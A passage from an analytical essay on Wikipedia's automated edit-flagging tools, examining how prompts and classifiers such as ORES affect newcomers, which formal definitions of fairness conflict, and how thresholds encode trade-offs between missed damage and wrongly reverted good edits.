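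The prompt also reduced the share of attempted edits that people completed, by 10% overall and by 24% on mobile devices. This makes the lower revert rate harder to interpret, because the people who gave up may have been about to publish the weakest edits. The two groups were about the same size, but 6,758 qualifying edits survived in the group without the prompt and 6,321 in the group with it. With the prompt, the wikis gained many more sourced edits but kept about 6% fewer qualifying edits.

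The effect on motivation is less clear than the report's headline suggests. Neisler writes that people who saw the prompt were 16% more likely to return in their second month. Of those who saw it, 71 of 900 (7.9%) returned, compared with 59 of 867 (6.8%) of those who didn't, a difference that chance alone would often produce (p ≈ 0.38). These figures also cover only people who had published an edit that nobody reverted. If the prompt drove away the least committed people, the rest would return at a higher rate even if it had encouraged nobody. If 10% of the people shown the prompt gave up because of it and never returned, the advantage would shrink from 16% to about 4%.

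The Wikimedia Foundation repeated the experiment on English Wikipedia in November and December 2025. The first two rows of the table come from its *Run a controlled experiment to evaluate impact of Reference Check at en.wiki*. The third row is the share of attempts that people published multiplied by the share of published edits that survived.

| | Desktop, no prompt | Desktop, prompt | Mobile, no prompt | Mobile, prompt |
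|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that people published | 94.0% | 87.6% | 74.1% | 69.4% |
| Published edits reverted within 48 hours | 24.5% | 22.1% | 43.6% | 33.3% |
| Attempts that led to a surviving edit (approximate) | 71% | 68% | 42% | 46% |

On mobile devices, the fall in reverts more than made up for the people who gave up, but on desktop it didn't. In its most cautious analysis, the foundation could not rule out that the fall in reverts was due to chance. It decided to switch the prompt on by default for newcomers, which is reasonable if sources matter more than the number of edits.

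Tone Check, a successor, uses a language model to detect promotional wording and prompts the author to reconsider it. The foundation began testing the tool on the French, Japanese and Portuguese Wikipedias in September 2025.

The plan for that test, the Wikimedia Foundation's *Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Tone Check*, is unusually explicit about how it translates motivation into a metric. One hypothesis is that newcomers will find the prompt encouraging because it clarifies what Wikipedia expects, and this is measured by the share of started edits that people publish and nobody reverts. A newcomer who publishes an edit in irritation and never returns therefore counts as encouraged if the edit isn't reverted. The plan treats whether people return as a secondary question. To limit discouragement, the team would pause the rollout if edit completion fell by 20% or more. Reference Check's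 24% fall on mobile devices in 2024 would have exceeded that limit.

In Tone Check's first two weeks, people completed 66.7% of the edits that triggered its prompt, compared with 68.3% of similar edits in the control group, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Report on Tone Check leading indicators*. Reverts fell by 5.3% on desktop computers and 19% on mobile devices, but the prompt had appeared in only 125 published edits, too few to confirm either change. Editors dismissed at least one prompt in 57% of those edits. The foundation later made the tool the default on the three wikis. When staff marked that step as done on Wikimedia Phabricator, the release to all wikis was still open.

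The Wikimedia Foundation now also uses the same model to find work for newcomers. Revise Tone shows them sentences in existing articles that may sound promotional, and the foundation gave it to half of the users on its pilot wikis from 31 March 2026. Staff explained on Wikimedia Phabricator that they published the test results as soon as the results reached statistical significance, then postponed a wider release to work on account creation. The foundation says the project's guiding goal is to increase the number of edits that survive for 48 hours by people with fewer than 100 edits, which again doesn't measure whether those people come back. Still, this use of the classifier gives beginners something useful to fix, rather than giving patrollers a reason to undo beginners' work.

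## Which definition of fairness fits what a community means by it?

Editors complained to the ORES team that the service was flagging acceptable edits. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Explore disparate impacts of damage detection and goodfaith prediction*, ORES looked "very skeptical" of newcomers and of people editing without an account. The complaint could mean that ORES flagged newcomers' edits too often, that it flagged too many of their good edits, or that a flag on a newcomer's edit was weaker evidence of damage than a flag on a veteran's. Each interpretation corresponds to a standard mathematical definition of fairness, and a classifier that satisfies one usually violates the others.

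### What should be equal?

Demographic parity requires a classifier to flag the same share of each group's edits:

P(flagged | newcomer) = P(flagged | veteran)

The bar means "given", so the left-hand side is the probability that the classifier flags an edit, given that a newcomer made it. The moral idea is that no group should bear more scrutiny than another. People who favour this definition often think that the groups don't differ, or that the recorded difference is a product of unfair treatment. If newcomers really do make damaging edits at a higher rate, even a perfect classifier is unfair under demographic parity, because it flags a larger share of their edits.

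Equal error rates, which researchers also call equalised odds, require the same false positive rate and the same recall in both groups:

P(flagged | good edit, newcomer) = P(flagged | good edit, veteran)

P(flagged | damaging edit, newcomer) = P(flagged | damaging edit, veteran)

Under this definition, what happens to people should depend on what they did. Someone who makes a good edit should run the same risk of having it wrongly flagged whether she joined yesterday or ten years ago.

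Equal precision, or predictive parity, requires a flag to mean the same thing in both groups:

P(damaging | flagged, newcomer) = P(damaging | flagged, veteran)

This definition reflects the idea that an accusation should rest on equally strong evidence no matter who is accused. It also lets patrollers treat all flags alike without checking who made the edit.

### Why the definitions conflict

Write *p* for a group's base rate, TPR for recall (the true positive rate), FPR for the false positive rate and PPV for precision (the positive predictive value). Of all the group's edits, a share *p* × TPR is damaging and flagged, and a share (1 − *p*) × FPR is good and flagged. The ratio of good to damaging edits among the flagged ones is therefore

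(1 − PPV)/PPV = (1 − *p*) × FPR ÷ (*p* × TPR)

and solving for the false positive rate gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and recall, only the first factor can differ between them, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. To see how large the difference can be, suppose newcomers and veterans each make 1,000 edits, 20% of the newcomers' edits and 2% of the veterans' are damaging, and the classifier has 50% precision and 80% recall for both groups.

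| | Newcomers | Veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging edits | 200 | 20 |
| Damaging edits flagged | 160 | 16 |
| Good edits | 800 | 980 |
| Good edits flagged | 160 | 16 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 1.6% |
| Share of all edits flagged | 32% | 3.2% |

A patroller would find this classifier fair, since half of its flags are correct in each group, newcomers and veterans. But a good edit by a newcomer is 12 times as likely to be flagged as a good edit by a veteran.

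Equalising a different measure moves the unfairness elsewhere. If the team kept recall at 80% and held the false positive rate at 5% for both groups, precision would be 80% for newcomers but about 25% for veterans, so about three in four flagged edits by veterans would be harmless. If the team flagged 10% of each group's edits, it would miss at least half of the newcomers' damaging edits, and at least 80% of its flags on veterans' edits would be false.

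*Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) credits Alexandra Chouldechova with proving that equal precision conflicts with equal error rates for yes-or-no classifiers. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues extended the result to risk scores and to demographic parity. The research followed an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, was biased against Black defendants.

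The conflict arises only when the base rates differ and the classifier flags some good edits. By the identity, a classifier that never flagged a good edit would have perfect precision and a false positive rate of zero in both groups, even if it missed some damage. The derivation doesn't depend on machine learning, so it also applies to a patroller who reads every edit and sometimes misjudges one. It does assume that somebody knows which edits are really damaging, and reverts are an unreliable guide to that.

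Kleinberg's group also showed that the definitions can all hold, even approximately, only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. In the invented example, if recall stays at 80% and the false positive rate falls to 0.1% for everyone, precision is 99.5% for newcomers and 94% for veterans. Most people could accept that gap, but few patrolling models are close to that accurate.

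Hsu's team looked for the best available compromise among the three definitions. Their method sorts scores into bins, then moves some people's scores to other bins, with different probabilities for each group. It changes the scores as little as possible while keeping violations of all three definitions below chosen limits. The method makes the trade-offs explicit, and in their experiments it improved several measures at once with a small loss of accuracy. But because the moves are random, two newcomers with the same original score could end up on different sides of a threshold, and a patroller would probably struggle to explain that to either of them.

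Equal error rates come closest of the three definitions to "don't bite the newcomers", but they don't quite capture the norm. A mistaken revert probably does more harm to a beginner than to a veteran, so a community that took the norm seriously might want a lower false positive rate for newcomers than for everyone else, which no definition based on equality requires.

### What a model may know about an editor

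A classifier's features, the facts it takes as input, affect how it treats each group. ORES uses an editor's registration status and experience, but not the warnings other editors have left them. Halfaker told Smith and colleagues that he wanted features to describe the edit itself, not people's reactions to earlier edits. He estimated that using warnings would let patrollers review half as many edits, and said he was "almost doubling the amount of work that they do" because he did not want to look at "rap sheets".

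The decision is understandable. A newcomer who got a warning for a clumsy first edit would have a higher score on her second, which would make another revert and another warning more likely. Any unfairness in how patrollers give warnings would also affect the scores.

Leaving out warnings as a feature affected more than patrollers, because it protected some good-faith editors at the expense of others. If including warnings really would halve the number of flagged edits while catching the same damage, precision would double. A rise from 25% to 50%, for instance, would cut the false positive rate by two-thirds, according to the identity above. Many people who now get a false flag would be spared one, including newcomers with no warnings. Editors who have a warning on record but have since learned to edit well would be worse off. The size of this effect is uncertain because Halfaker's figure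 is an estimate he gave in an interview.

Excluding warnings while keeping registration status is also odd. Editors receive warnings for something they did, whereas editing without an account is permitted and harms nobody. Smith and colleagues recommend that designers consider accepting a less accurate model when a feature disadvantages a whole class of users, even if this makes more work for the community. That recommendation applies better to registration status than to warnings.

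Patrollers use the same cue without any model. A guide to editing Wikipedia advises people who fight vandalism to "consider the source". The philosopher Paul de Laat has argued that tools should not even display whether an editor has an account. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, adopt his view of the danger, which they call overprofiling, where moderators scrutinise people who show a suspicious sign and overlook similar misbehaviour by others.

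### How later models measured their own bias

*Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* aims to reduce the bias against unregistered editors. It compares several versions of its model, trained with and without information about the editor, with ORES on a week of edits. It measures bias by dividing the share of unregistered editors' edits that a model flags by the same share for registered editors. Demographic parity would give a ratio of 1.

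| | ROC AUC | Precision at 75% recall | Ratio of flag rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORES | 0.84 | 22% | 20.02 |
| New model with editor information | 0.88 | 28% | 9.54 |
| New model without editor information | 0.84 | 20% | 3.08 |

In the data, editors had reverted unregistered people's edits 7.93 times as often as registered people's. The team called a model fairer the closer its ratio came to 7.93. By that standard, the version with a ratio of 9.54 is the fairest of the three, and the version with a ratio of 3.08 is too lenient towards unregistered editors.

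The target requires the ratio of flag rates to match the ratio of base rates. A group's flag rate equals its base rate × recall ÷ precision, so the ratios match whenever recall ÷ precision is the same in both groups. The invented classifier in the earlier table passes this test because it flags newcomers' edits 10 times as often, and those edits are damaging 10 times as often. But it also flags newcomers' good edits 12 times as often. Since the real target comes from reverts, it includes any extra harshness patrollers already show toward newcomers.

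The version without editor information deserves more attention than it got, because it roughly matched ORES's accuracy and had a far lower ratio. Patrollers using it instead of the more accurate version would have had to open five flagged edits, rather than 3.6, to find one that somebody had reverted, which is about 40% more work. By his own estimate, Halfaker had accepted a larger increase to keep warnings out. Patrollers would have lost little when comparing unregistered people's edits with each other, since the two versions were almost equally good there (0.79 and 0.78). Editor information therefore helped mainly by ranking unregistered people above registered ones and by telling registered editors apart.

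Two years later, *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) used the same ratio for a model that detects vandalism on Wikidata, but counted a lower ratio as fairer, whatever the ratio in the data. ORES scored 5.69, the new model 4.43 and a version of it that used only the content of the edit 2.07. Among registered editors, the corresponding ratios for new accounts compared with experienced ones were 1.37, 1.24 and 1.08.

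Trokhymovych and colleagues write that it is "unacceptable for the model to discriminate based on this characteristic", meaning inexperience or the lack of an account. They still chose the model that uses editor information, because they wanted to balance fairness against accuracy and needed a model that worked when information about the content was missing. The gain in accuracy was considerable, since patrollers would need to check 29% of edits to find 99% of the vandalism with the new model, compared with 55% with ORES. The choice is defensible, but the team applied a less strict standard than the one it stated.

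A reader who compared only the two projects' ratios would not notice that the projects defined success differently. The ratios also depend on the threshold, so a wiki that sets its own threshold will get a different ratio.

### Temporary accounts

Wikipedia has since changed how it identifies the group that these ratios describe. People who edited without logging in used to be identified by their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. To hide these addresses, the Wikimedia Foundation now gives these editors temporary accounts with automatically generated names. The change began on a few smaller wikis in late 2024 and reached English Wikipedia in November 2025.

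The change created a problem for the revert risk models, which were trained to treat editors as either anonymous or registered. Temporary accounts have an age and an edit count, like registered accounts, so without an adjustment the models would have classified their owners as ordinary registered users. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *RevertRisk model readiness for temporary accounts*, engineers decided to classify temporary accounts as anonymous and overwrite their other features until there was enough data to train on. This was technically sound because the models had not been trained on anonymous editors with a history, but it also means that someone who makes ten good edits from a temporary account gets no credit for them.

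The decision also carried over the language-agnostic model's bias against unregistered editors, which Wikimedia Phabricator's *Evaluate the impact of temporary accounts on automoderator* treats as known. Since November 2025, communities have been able to choose the multilingual model for Automoderator instead, according to a Phabricator notice.

Patrollers don't seem to have changed their behaviour much either. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate the overall effects of the Temp Accounts minor pilot deployment* compares the 90 days before and after the first rollout with the same periods in 2019 and 2022, and finds no significant change in the revert rate for people who were not logged in. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Analyzing the roll-out of temp accounts on major pilots* finds the same for larger wikis in mid-2025, using 30-day periods. The foundation's analysts describe both studies as quick,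 and neither rules out a modest effect.

Blocking did change on the first wikis, where blocks on IP addresses fell from 35.3% of all blocks to 7.6% as administrators blocked temporary accounts instead. For English Wikipedia, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Follow-up investigation of temporary accounts deployment on large wikis* finds a similar shift in blocks and no significant change in the number of edits or registrations, but gives no revert rates. The new accounts improve privacy, but on the evidence so far, patrollers and models treat edits from the people using them no more leniently than before.

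### From flags to reverts

All these ratios concern flags, but editors notice reverts. A patroller decides whether to revert a flagged edit, and can correct the model's bias or add to it. TeBlunthuis and colleagues measured the combined result of the model's flags and the patrollers' decisions on 23 Wikipedias between January 2019 and March 2020.

The researchers studied the filters on the page that lists recent changes, which mark edits with coloured dots according to their ORES scores. A yellow dot means "maybe damaging", an orange one "likely damaging" and a red one "very likely damaging". They used a regression discontinuity design, which would also suit Automoderator. It compares edits just above a threshold, which get the dot, with edits just below it, which don't. The researchers used edits within 0.03 of each threshold and allowed for reverts generally becoming more common as the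 score rises, so any sudden jump in reverts at the threshold should be an effect of the dot. They excluded edits by bots and counted only reverts by somebody else within 48 hours.

The dots had a large effect. Just below the "maybe damaging" threshold, patrollers reverted about 6% of edits, and just above it about 17%. At "likely damaging" the rate jumped from about 25% to 47%, and at "very likely damaging" from about 73% to 80%. (These and the following percentages are the statistical model's estimates for English Wikipedia, which the researchers describe as representative of the others.)

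The jumps differed between groups.

| Threshold and group | Reverted just below | Reverted just above |
|---|---|---|
| "Maybe damaging", unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| "Maybe damaging", registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| "Likely damaging", unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| "Likely damaging", registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| "Maybe damaging", registered without a user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| "Maybe damaging", registered with a user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

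When edits had no dot, patrollers reverted those by unregistered users two to three times as often as those by registered users with similar scores. When edits had a dot, the gap in revert rates narrowed from 9 to 5 percentage points at the lower threshold and from 18 to 6 at the middle one. The dots apparently led patrollers to notice bad edits by registered users that they would otherwise have missed.

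ORES is itself biased against unregistered editors. TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared its predictions with volunteers' labels and found that it overestimated damage by unregistered editors in particular. If this is right, an unregistered editor's edit is on average less damaging than a registered editor's edit with the same score, so patrollers had even less reason to revert it more often. A biased model can therefore make the whole decision process more equal on one measure if the people using it would otherwise have relied on a cruder cue, and an audit of the model alone would not have shown this.

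The dots had the opposite effect on registered editors without a user page. A user page is an editor's profile, and editors who haven't created one have their names shown in red, which marks them as probably new. At the "maybe damaging" threshold, the gap between registered editors with and without a user page grew from under 2 percentage points to almost 11. The researchers found no clear difference at the two higher thresholds, where very few edits came from people with user pages. They suggest that patrollers may not have been especially suspicious of missing user pages to begin with, which would fit the small initial gap. The dots would then have had little unfairness to correct, and the model's own bias would have affected patrollers' decisions. Or the dots may replace some cues and reinforce others. Either way, a team that had checked only registration status would have concluded that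 its tool helped newcomers, even though some of them were doing worse.

The improvement is limited even for unregistered editors. At the "very likely damaging" threshold, the dot raised the odds of a revert slightly more for them than for registered editors, though this estimate is less reliable because bots also act on that threshold on some wikis. At the lower thresholds, the gap narrowed only because reverts of registered editors' edits rose faster. Nobody near a threshold was reverted less because of a dot, so the narrower gap offers little reassurance to anyone who cares about equality because reverts drive beginners away.

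The study also compares edits with similar scores rather than all edits by each group. ORES gives unregistered people's edits higher scores, and they made 45% of the edits near the "maybe damaging" threshold, 87% of those near "likely damaging" and 94% of those near "very likely damaging". TeBlunthuis and colleagues describe greater demographic parity, but a system could revert both groups equally at every score and still revert far more of one group's edits overall. The researchers also tried to test whether reverts became more equal after the filters arrived, but revert rates fluctuated too much over time to tell.

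### Reverts that the community rejects

Equal revert rates aren't necessarily fair if one group's edits deserve to be reverted more often. To judge whether a revert was deserved, TeBlunthuis and colleagues used the community's own behaviour, calling a revert controversial if someone other than the two editors involved undid it. This definition relies on Wikipedians' shared sense of when a revert is justified. They treat a controversial revert as a sign of a false positive by the whole system.

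For unregistered editors, flagging an edit with a dot slightly reduced the share of reverts that were controversial, from 3.08% to 2.81% at the "likely damaging" threshold and from 3.33% to 2.92% at "very likely damaging". The researchers found no clear change at the lowest threshold, or for registered editors without user pages. They could not tell whether the effect differed between the groups, so the study does not show that flags made error rates more equal.

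TeBlunthuis and colleagues take the decrease as evidence of a lower false positive rate. But they measured the share of *reverts* that were controversial, which is closer to precision. The false positive rate is the share of *good edits* that are reverted, and the dots greatly increased the number of reverts. At "likely damaging", about 33.5% × 3.08%, or 1.0%, of unregistered people's edits were controversially reverted without the dot, and about 50.2% × 2.81%, or 1.4%, with it. By this rough calculation, each revert was slightly less likely to be controversial, but more people had an edit reverted when another editor thought it shouldn't have been. Whether the tool made moderation fairer to unregistered people therefore depends on which definition one prefers.

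Like the foundation's count of contested reverts, the measure misses mistakes that nobody contests. Its advantage over the textbook definitions is that it is based on what Wikipedians do when they think a revert is unjust.

### Procedure and context

When two edits have nearly the same score but fall on opposite sides of the "likely damaging" threshold, patrollers revert one about a quarter of the time and the other nearly half the time. Many people would call this unfair to the editors even if it happened equally often in every group, and no definition of fairness that compares group averages can detect it. TeBlunthuis and colleagues question whether moderation tools should use thresholds at all. They point to Huggle, which sorts edits by likely damage so that patrollers can start with the worst.

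In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst and colleagues argue more broadly that a formula can't capture all of fairness, because fairness is partly a matter of procedure and context, and people must be able to contest what it means. They also warn against treating the model as the whole system and leaving out the people who act on its output. Two wikis could have identical error rates even if newcomers on only one of them learn why somebody reverted their edits and whom to ask.

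A defender of formal criteria can answer part of this by drawing the boundary more widely. TeBlunthuis and colleagues did this by measuring reverts instead of flags, and their results on user pages show the kind of side effect that Selbst's group said designers would miss. Formal measures also have an advantage over procedures such as appeals, which help only those who use them. A false positive rate includes the newcomer who gives up after a revert without appealing. From complaints alone, ORES's critics would have known that it seemed more likely to flag unregistered editors, but not that it flagged them 20 times as often.

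The reply is weaker on the choice between definitions. TeBlunthuis and colleagues advise the operators of flagging systems to keep measuring the fairness of the whole decision process and to improve it according to their values. The operators must then decide which measure matters, and on Wikipedia the people who would discuss that choice are mostly experienced editors with user pages, whom both ORES and the patrollers already treat most leniently.

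## How are competing values traded off in one classifier?

Communities want more from a classifier than fairness, however they measure it. Wikipedia's patrollers want to catch damage without reading every edit, and they want newcomers to stay. But each edit gets a single damage score, and lowering the threshold to catch more damage also flags more good edits. Designers have three formal ways to settle such conflicts. They can give each kind of mistake a weight and minimise the weighted sum, optimise one quantity under a constraint on another, or build a menu of models and let people choose one.

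### The price of a mistake

Suppose a false positive costs c_FP, a false negative costs c_FN and correct decisions cost nothing. The weighted sum is

total cost = c_FP × number of false positives + c_FN × number of false negatives

The best threshold follows from looking at one edit. If the edit is bad with probability *p*, flagging it costs (1 − *p*) × c_FP on average, and leaving it alone costs *p* × c_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

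*p* × c_FN > (1 − *p*) × c_FP

which rearranges to

*p* > c_FP ÷ (c_FP + c_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. A criminal justice expert interviewed for *Keeping Designers in the Loop* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) imagined stakeholders calling a false positive "three times worse than a false negative". That puts the threshold at 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 0.75. A wiki community worried about discouraging newcomers could apply the 3-to-1 ratio to newcomers' edits and a 1-to-1 ratio to everyone else's.

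The rule can also be used to work out the cost ratio that a threshold implies. A threshold of 0.99 is right only for someone who thinks a false positive is 99 times as bad as a false negative, so a developer who picks a threshold without thinking about costs has still chosen how to weigh one error against the other.

Giving every false negative the same weight is crude, because libel does more harm than a broken table. Smith and colleagues ask how the harm of leaving a well-meant but very damaging edit in place for a given time compares with the benefit of not discouraging its author. The formula has no term for time or severity. Designers can add both, but then somebody has to estimate them. A weighted sum also allows any number of newcomers to be wrongly reverted if the tool catches enough vandalism. People who think that number should be limited will want a constraint instead.

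### What a score of 0.5 means

The rule requires the score to be a real probability. A score is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the edits that score 0.7 turn out to be bad. A weight in the training loss can break calibration without users of the scores noticing.

In *Wikipedia ORES Explorer*, Ye, Yuan and colleagues replicated the English "damaging" model with the same algorithm and settings, including a weight of 10 on damaging edits and 1 on all others. The usual reason for such a weight is that damage is rare. About 96% of the training edits were not damaging, so an unweighted model would seldom give a high score.

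With a weight *w* on damaging edits, the average log loss for edits that are damaging with probability *p* and get the score *s* is

−*w* × *p* × ln *s* − (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *s*)

This is lowest when *s* = *wp* ÷ (*wp* + 1 − *p*). Solving for *p* gives the probability behind a score:

*p* = *s* ÷ (*s* + *w*(1 − *s*))

| Score, with a weight of 10 | Probability of damage in an ideally fitted model |
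|---|---|
| 0.32 | 4% |
| 0.50 | 9% |
| 0.61 | 14% |
| 0.90 | 47% |
| 0.99 | 91% |

Real models don't fit ideally, so the table is only a guide. But a score of 0.5 would mean about a 1 in 11 chance that an edit is damaging, even though it looks like an even chance. Flagging everything above 0.5 then amounts to treating a missed damaging edit as ten times as bad as a false alarm. That may suit a patrolling filter, but it is a problem when a developer mistakes the score for a probability. Ye and colleagues found that some tool designers used 50% simply because it looked like the default.

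### Limits instead of prices

Many volunteers could say how much damage they are willing to miss, but few could say how many false alarms one missed hoax is worth. ORES let tool developers set a limit on one measure and ask for the best value of another. In Halfaker and Geiger's examples, a developer of an automatic reverting bot could ask for the highest recall with a precision of at least 0.9, and a developer of a patrolling tool could ask for the highest filter rate, the share of edits that patrollers need not read, with a recall of at least 0.75.

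For English Wikipedia, one answer to the second request was a threshold of 0.32. Patrollers would read 11% of edits and find 75% of the damage, and 23% of the flagged edits would be damaging. No one had to say how much worse a missed damaging edit is than a false alarm, but the limit implies a ratio. By the formula above, an edit that scores 0.32 has about a 4% chance of being damaging, so flagging it means treating one missed damaging edit as about 21 times as bad as a false alarm. Patrollers might or might not agree with that ratio if asked.

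Limits adapt to new versions of a model more easily than fixed thresholds do. When the ORES team released a new version, Wikipedia's software repeated the request and received a new threshold, so patrollers kept roughly the same recall even though the scores had changed. The drawback is that a limit only distinguishes acceptable recall from unacceptable recall. Under this request, a recall of 74% is unacceptable however much reading it saves, and raising recall above 75% has no added value.

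### A bot that was wrong three times out of four

PatruBOT, a Spanish Wikipedia bot that Smith and colleagues call Patrobot, shows what can happen without a suitable limit. A volunteer wrote it soon after ORES released a "damaging" model for that wiki. It instantly reverted any edit that the model rated more likely to be damaging than not. Its precision was 25%, so it removed three acceptable edits for every damaging one.

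If the scores had been calibrated, at least half of the reverted edits would have been damaging. The scores must therefore have overstated the chance of damage among the edits the bot acted on. A training weight like the English one would have this effect, but there are other possible causes, and neither account of the incident gives the Spanish model's weights. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Deploy ORES filters to Spanish Wikipedia* (2016), a volunteer explains that the bot used the newer models because ORES had switched off the older "reverted" model. Editors generally had the impression that false positives had increased, which the volunteer found very unexpected. The same score can mean different things in two models, so a threshold that worked for the old model might have been far too low for the new one.

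The English patrolling filter had a precision of 23%, slightly lower than PatruBOT's. This was a reasonable tradeoff for finding three-quarters of the damage, because a person read each edit before acting on it. PatruBOT acted without that review. Halfaker advised Smith and colleagues to "set precision, then optimize for recall", which is clearly the right order for a bot.

Two papers co-written by Halfaker differ on how the episode ended. Smith and colleagues write that the bot ran for weeks and that the community could not turn it off. According to Halfaker and Geiger, confused editors first asked the ORES team why ORES disliked their edits. Spanish Wikipedians then reviewed the bot's reverts together on wiki pages and agreed that it should stop, and an administrator quickly blocked its account. The bot may have run for weeks before the block, but the claim that the community could not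 turn it off is hard to reconcile with the second account. The difference matters because the case for letting volunteers experiment freely with scores rests partly on the community's power to stop a bad experiment.

### The same limit on many wikis

In 2025, Wikimedia's engineers used a 15% limit on false positives to set thresholds for Thai and Urdu Wikipedia in a dashboard that shows moderators risky edits. The same limit applied to more than 150 other wikis. A flagged edit counted as a false positive if nobody reverted it, whether or not it was damaging.

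The engineers posted the resulting counts on Wikimedia Phabricator. On German Wikipedia, the threshold flagged 108,265 of 135,169 reverted edits, a recall of 80%. It also flagged 486,875 edits that nobody reverted, so precision was 18%. The same calculation gives very different results for three other wikis.

| Wikipedia | Threshold | Share of edits reverted | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
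| Lithuanian | 0.352 | 4.5% | 97% | 23% |
| German | 0.560 | 4.0% | 80% | 18% |
| Malay | 0.943 | 7.6% | 30% | 14% |
| Urdu | 0.260 | 0.2% | 80% | 1% |

The model separates reverted from unreverted edits about equally well in German and Urdu, where recall and the false positive rate match. Precision differs only because reverts are much rarer on Urdu Wikipedia. On Malay Wikipedia, the model catches only twice as many reverted edits as a program that flagged 15% of edits at random. Every wiki in the table meets the 15% limit, so a team that looked only at the limit would not see that the filter works well in Lithuanian and poorly in Malay.

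The thresholds also show that these scores are not calibrated. If they were probabilities of a revert, editors would have reverted at least 94% of the flagged Malay edits, not 14%.

The limit keeps the number of flags roughly in proportion to the number of edits, but the number of people available to read them varies much more. Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia has 26 active editors and about 109,000 edits a month. At a 15% rate, it would get about 16,000 flags a month, more than 600 for each active editor. The smallest wikis had too little data to set a threshold. The Tahitian sample had 83 edits, of which editors had reverted six. The calculated threshold flagged none of those six, but it flagged 22 of the other 77, a false positive rate of 29%.

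These thresholds are easier to defend for a dashboard than for a bot, because a moderator who opens a harmless edit loses only a little time. On a wiki where few people check edits, some of the "false positives" are probably damaging edits that the dashboard would help someone find.

### Values written backwards

A team can also penalize or limit the wrong type of error. Smith and colleagues define a false positive as a high-quality edit that the model wrongly predicts to be damaging, yet they ask for few false negatives to protect newcomers. Their two other sample requests make the same mistake. They suggest the fewest false negatives for an automatic anti-vandalism bot and the fewest false positives for a tool that helps people review edits.

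A bot that reverts every edit would meet the literal request for a bot, because it would miss no damage. A review tool that flags nothing would meet the literal request for a review tool. All three requests make sense if "positive" means a good edit, so the paper probably switched conventions once instead of making three separate mistakes. A human reader can work this out from context, but an optimiser would apply the formula as written.

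The terms confuse other people too. One Wikipedian who tested Ye and colleagues' tool admitted always forgetting what the two rates meant, and a user-experience designer changed their mind mid-answer about which kind of error to reduce. Yu and colleagues, who studied predictions of reoffending, define a false negative as releasing a defendant who will reoffend. They report that many participants preferred to reduce false negatives, but say these participants "prioritized releasing defendants who might re-offend", which seems to be the opposite preference.

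An easy precaution is to write "good edits reverted" and "damage missed" instead of the technical terms. A team can also check its objective by computing it for a program that flags every edit and one that flags none. If an objective meant to protect newcomers gives a better score to the program that flags every edit, the team has written it backwards.

### Choosing from a menu

People who set weights or limits have to state a preference before they see its consequences. Yu and colleagues propose showing the consequences first. Their method generates many models and keeps the Pareto-optimal ones, meaning that no other model does better on one criterion without doing worse on another. People then explore these models on a screen and choose one.

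The researchers tried this with American court records, using a balanced sample of 1,500 Black and 1,500 white defendants. They measured unfairness as the larger of two gaps between the groups, one in the number of false positives and the other in the number of false negatives. Along their curve of models, this measure fell from 158 to 21 while total errors rose from 1,253 to 1,651, or about three extra errors for each one-point reduction. They used counts instead of rates because counts are easier to explain, but equal counts do not mean equal rates if one group has more reoffenders. The model with the smallest gap also looks like a poor option. If the totals refer to all 3,000 defendants, it was wrong about 55% of them, which is worse than a coin toss. A menu of models should probably mark such points, since someone who cares only about the gap could choose one without realising how inaccurate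 it is.

The researchers analysed answers from 286 crowdworkers, some of whom explored the models as diagrams, some as plain text and some not at all. Those who saw no models answered 37% of the questions about trade-offs correctly, compared with 56% for those who saw diagrams and 66% for those who saw text. Seeing the models helped people understand the trade-offs, but they still disagreed about which model to choose. About 22% chose the one with the smallest gap between the groups and 17% the one with the fewest errors. A team that averaged these choices could produce a compromise that suits neither camp.

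The screens also led 22% of participants to trust the predictions more and 25% to trust them less. One participant who lost trust said the settings could produce almost any result the researchers wanted. This is a fair description of what the menu shows, and arguably a reason to show it. One of the six experts in the study said the interface makes a trade-off clear but "cannot help with the normative questions".

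*Orbit* (2024) applies a similar idea to ranking systems by displaying the objectives next to the ranked items. Participants in its user study explored bigger changes and more complex objectives as a result. The paper suggests that less technical stakeholders could use such a tool to help design models, but presents this as a hope for the future.

### Ten designers and a slider

Ye and colleagues built a menu of this kind for ORES. Their website, ORES Explorer, has a slider for the threshold and shows how the error rates change as the user moves it. Another page compares newcomers with experienced editors, and a third recommends thresholds for different uses. Ten people tried it, five from Wikipedia and five from outside, mostly designers and product managers. Each had to design either a bot or a tool for human reviewers.

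The three people who designed bots chose an average threshold of 0.61, and the seven who designed review tools chose 0.48. The higher threshold for bots makes sense, since a bot should be more cautious. Wikipedians also chose higher thresholds than outsiders (0.58 versus 0.46). Ye and colleagues suggest that Wikipedians know how tiring false alarms are, but with ten people the difference could easily be due to chance or to who designed which tool.

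The thresholds are more worrying. With a weight of 10, an edit that scores 0.61 has roughly a 14% chance of being damaging, so these bots would have reverted many edits that were probably fine. The participants could hardly have known this, because the researchers had chosen a sample of 500 edits in which half were damaging, to make damage visible on the screen. In such a sample, about 79% of edits that score 0.61 would be damaging.

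The same sample makes the filter look much more precise than it is. At the English threshold of 0.32, the filter catches 75% of damaging edits and flags 8.7% of good ones. Its precision is the 23% mentioned above on ordinary traffic, but about 90% in a sample where half the edits are damaging. Eight of the ten participants said they trusted the model more after using the site, and some of that trust may have come from the sample.

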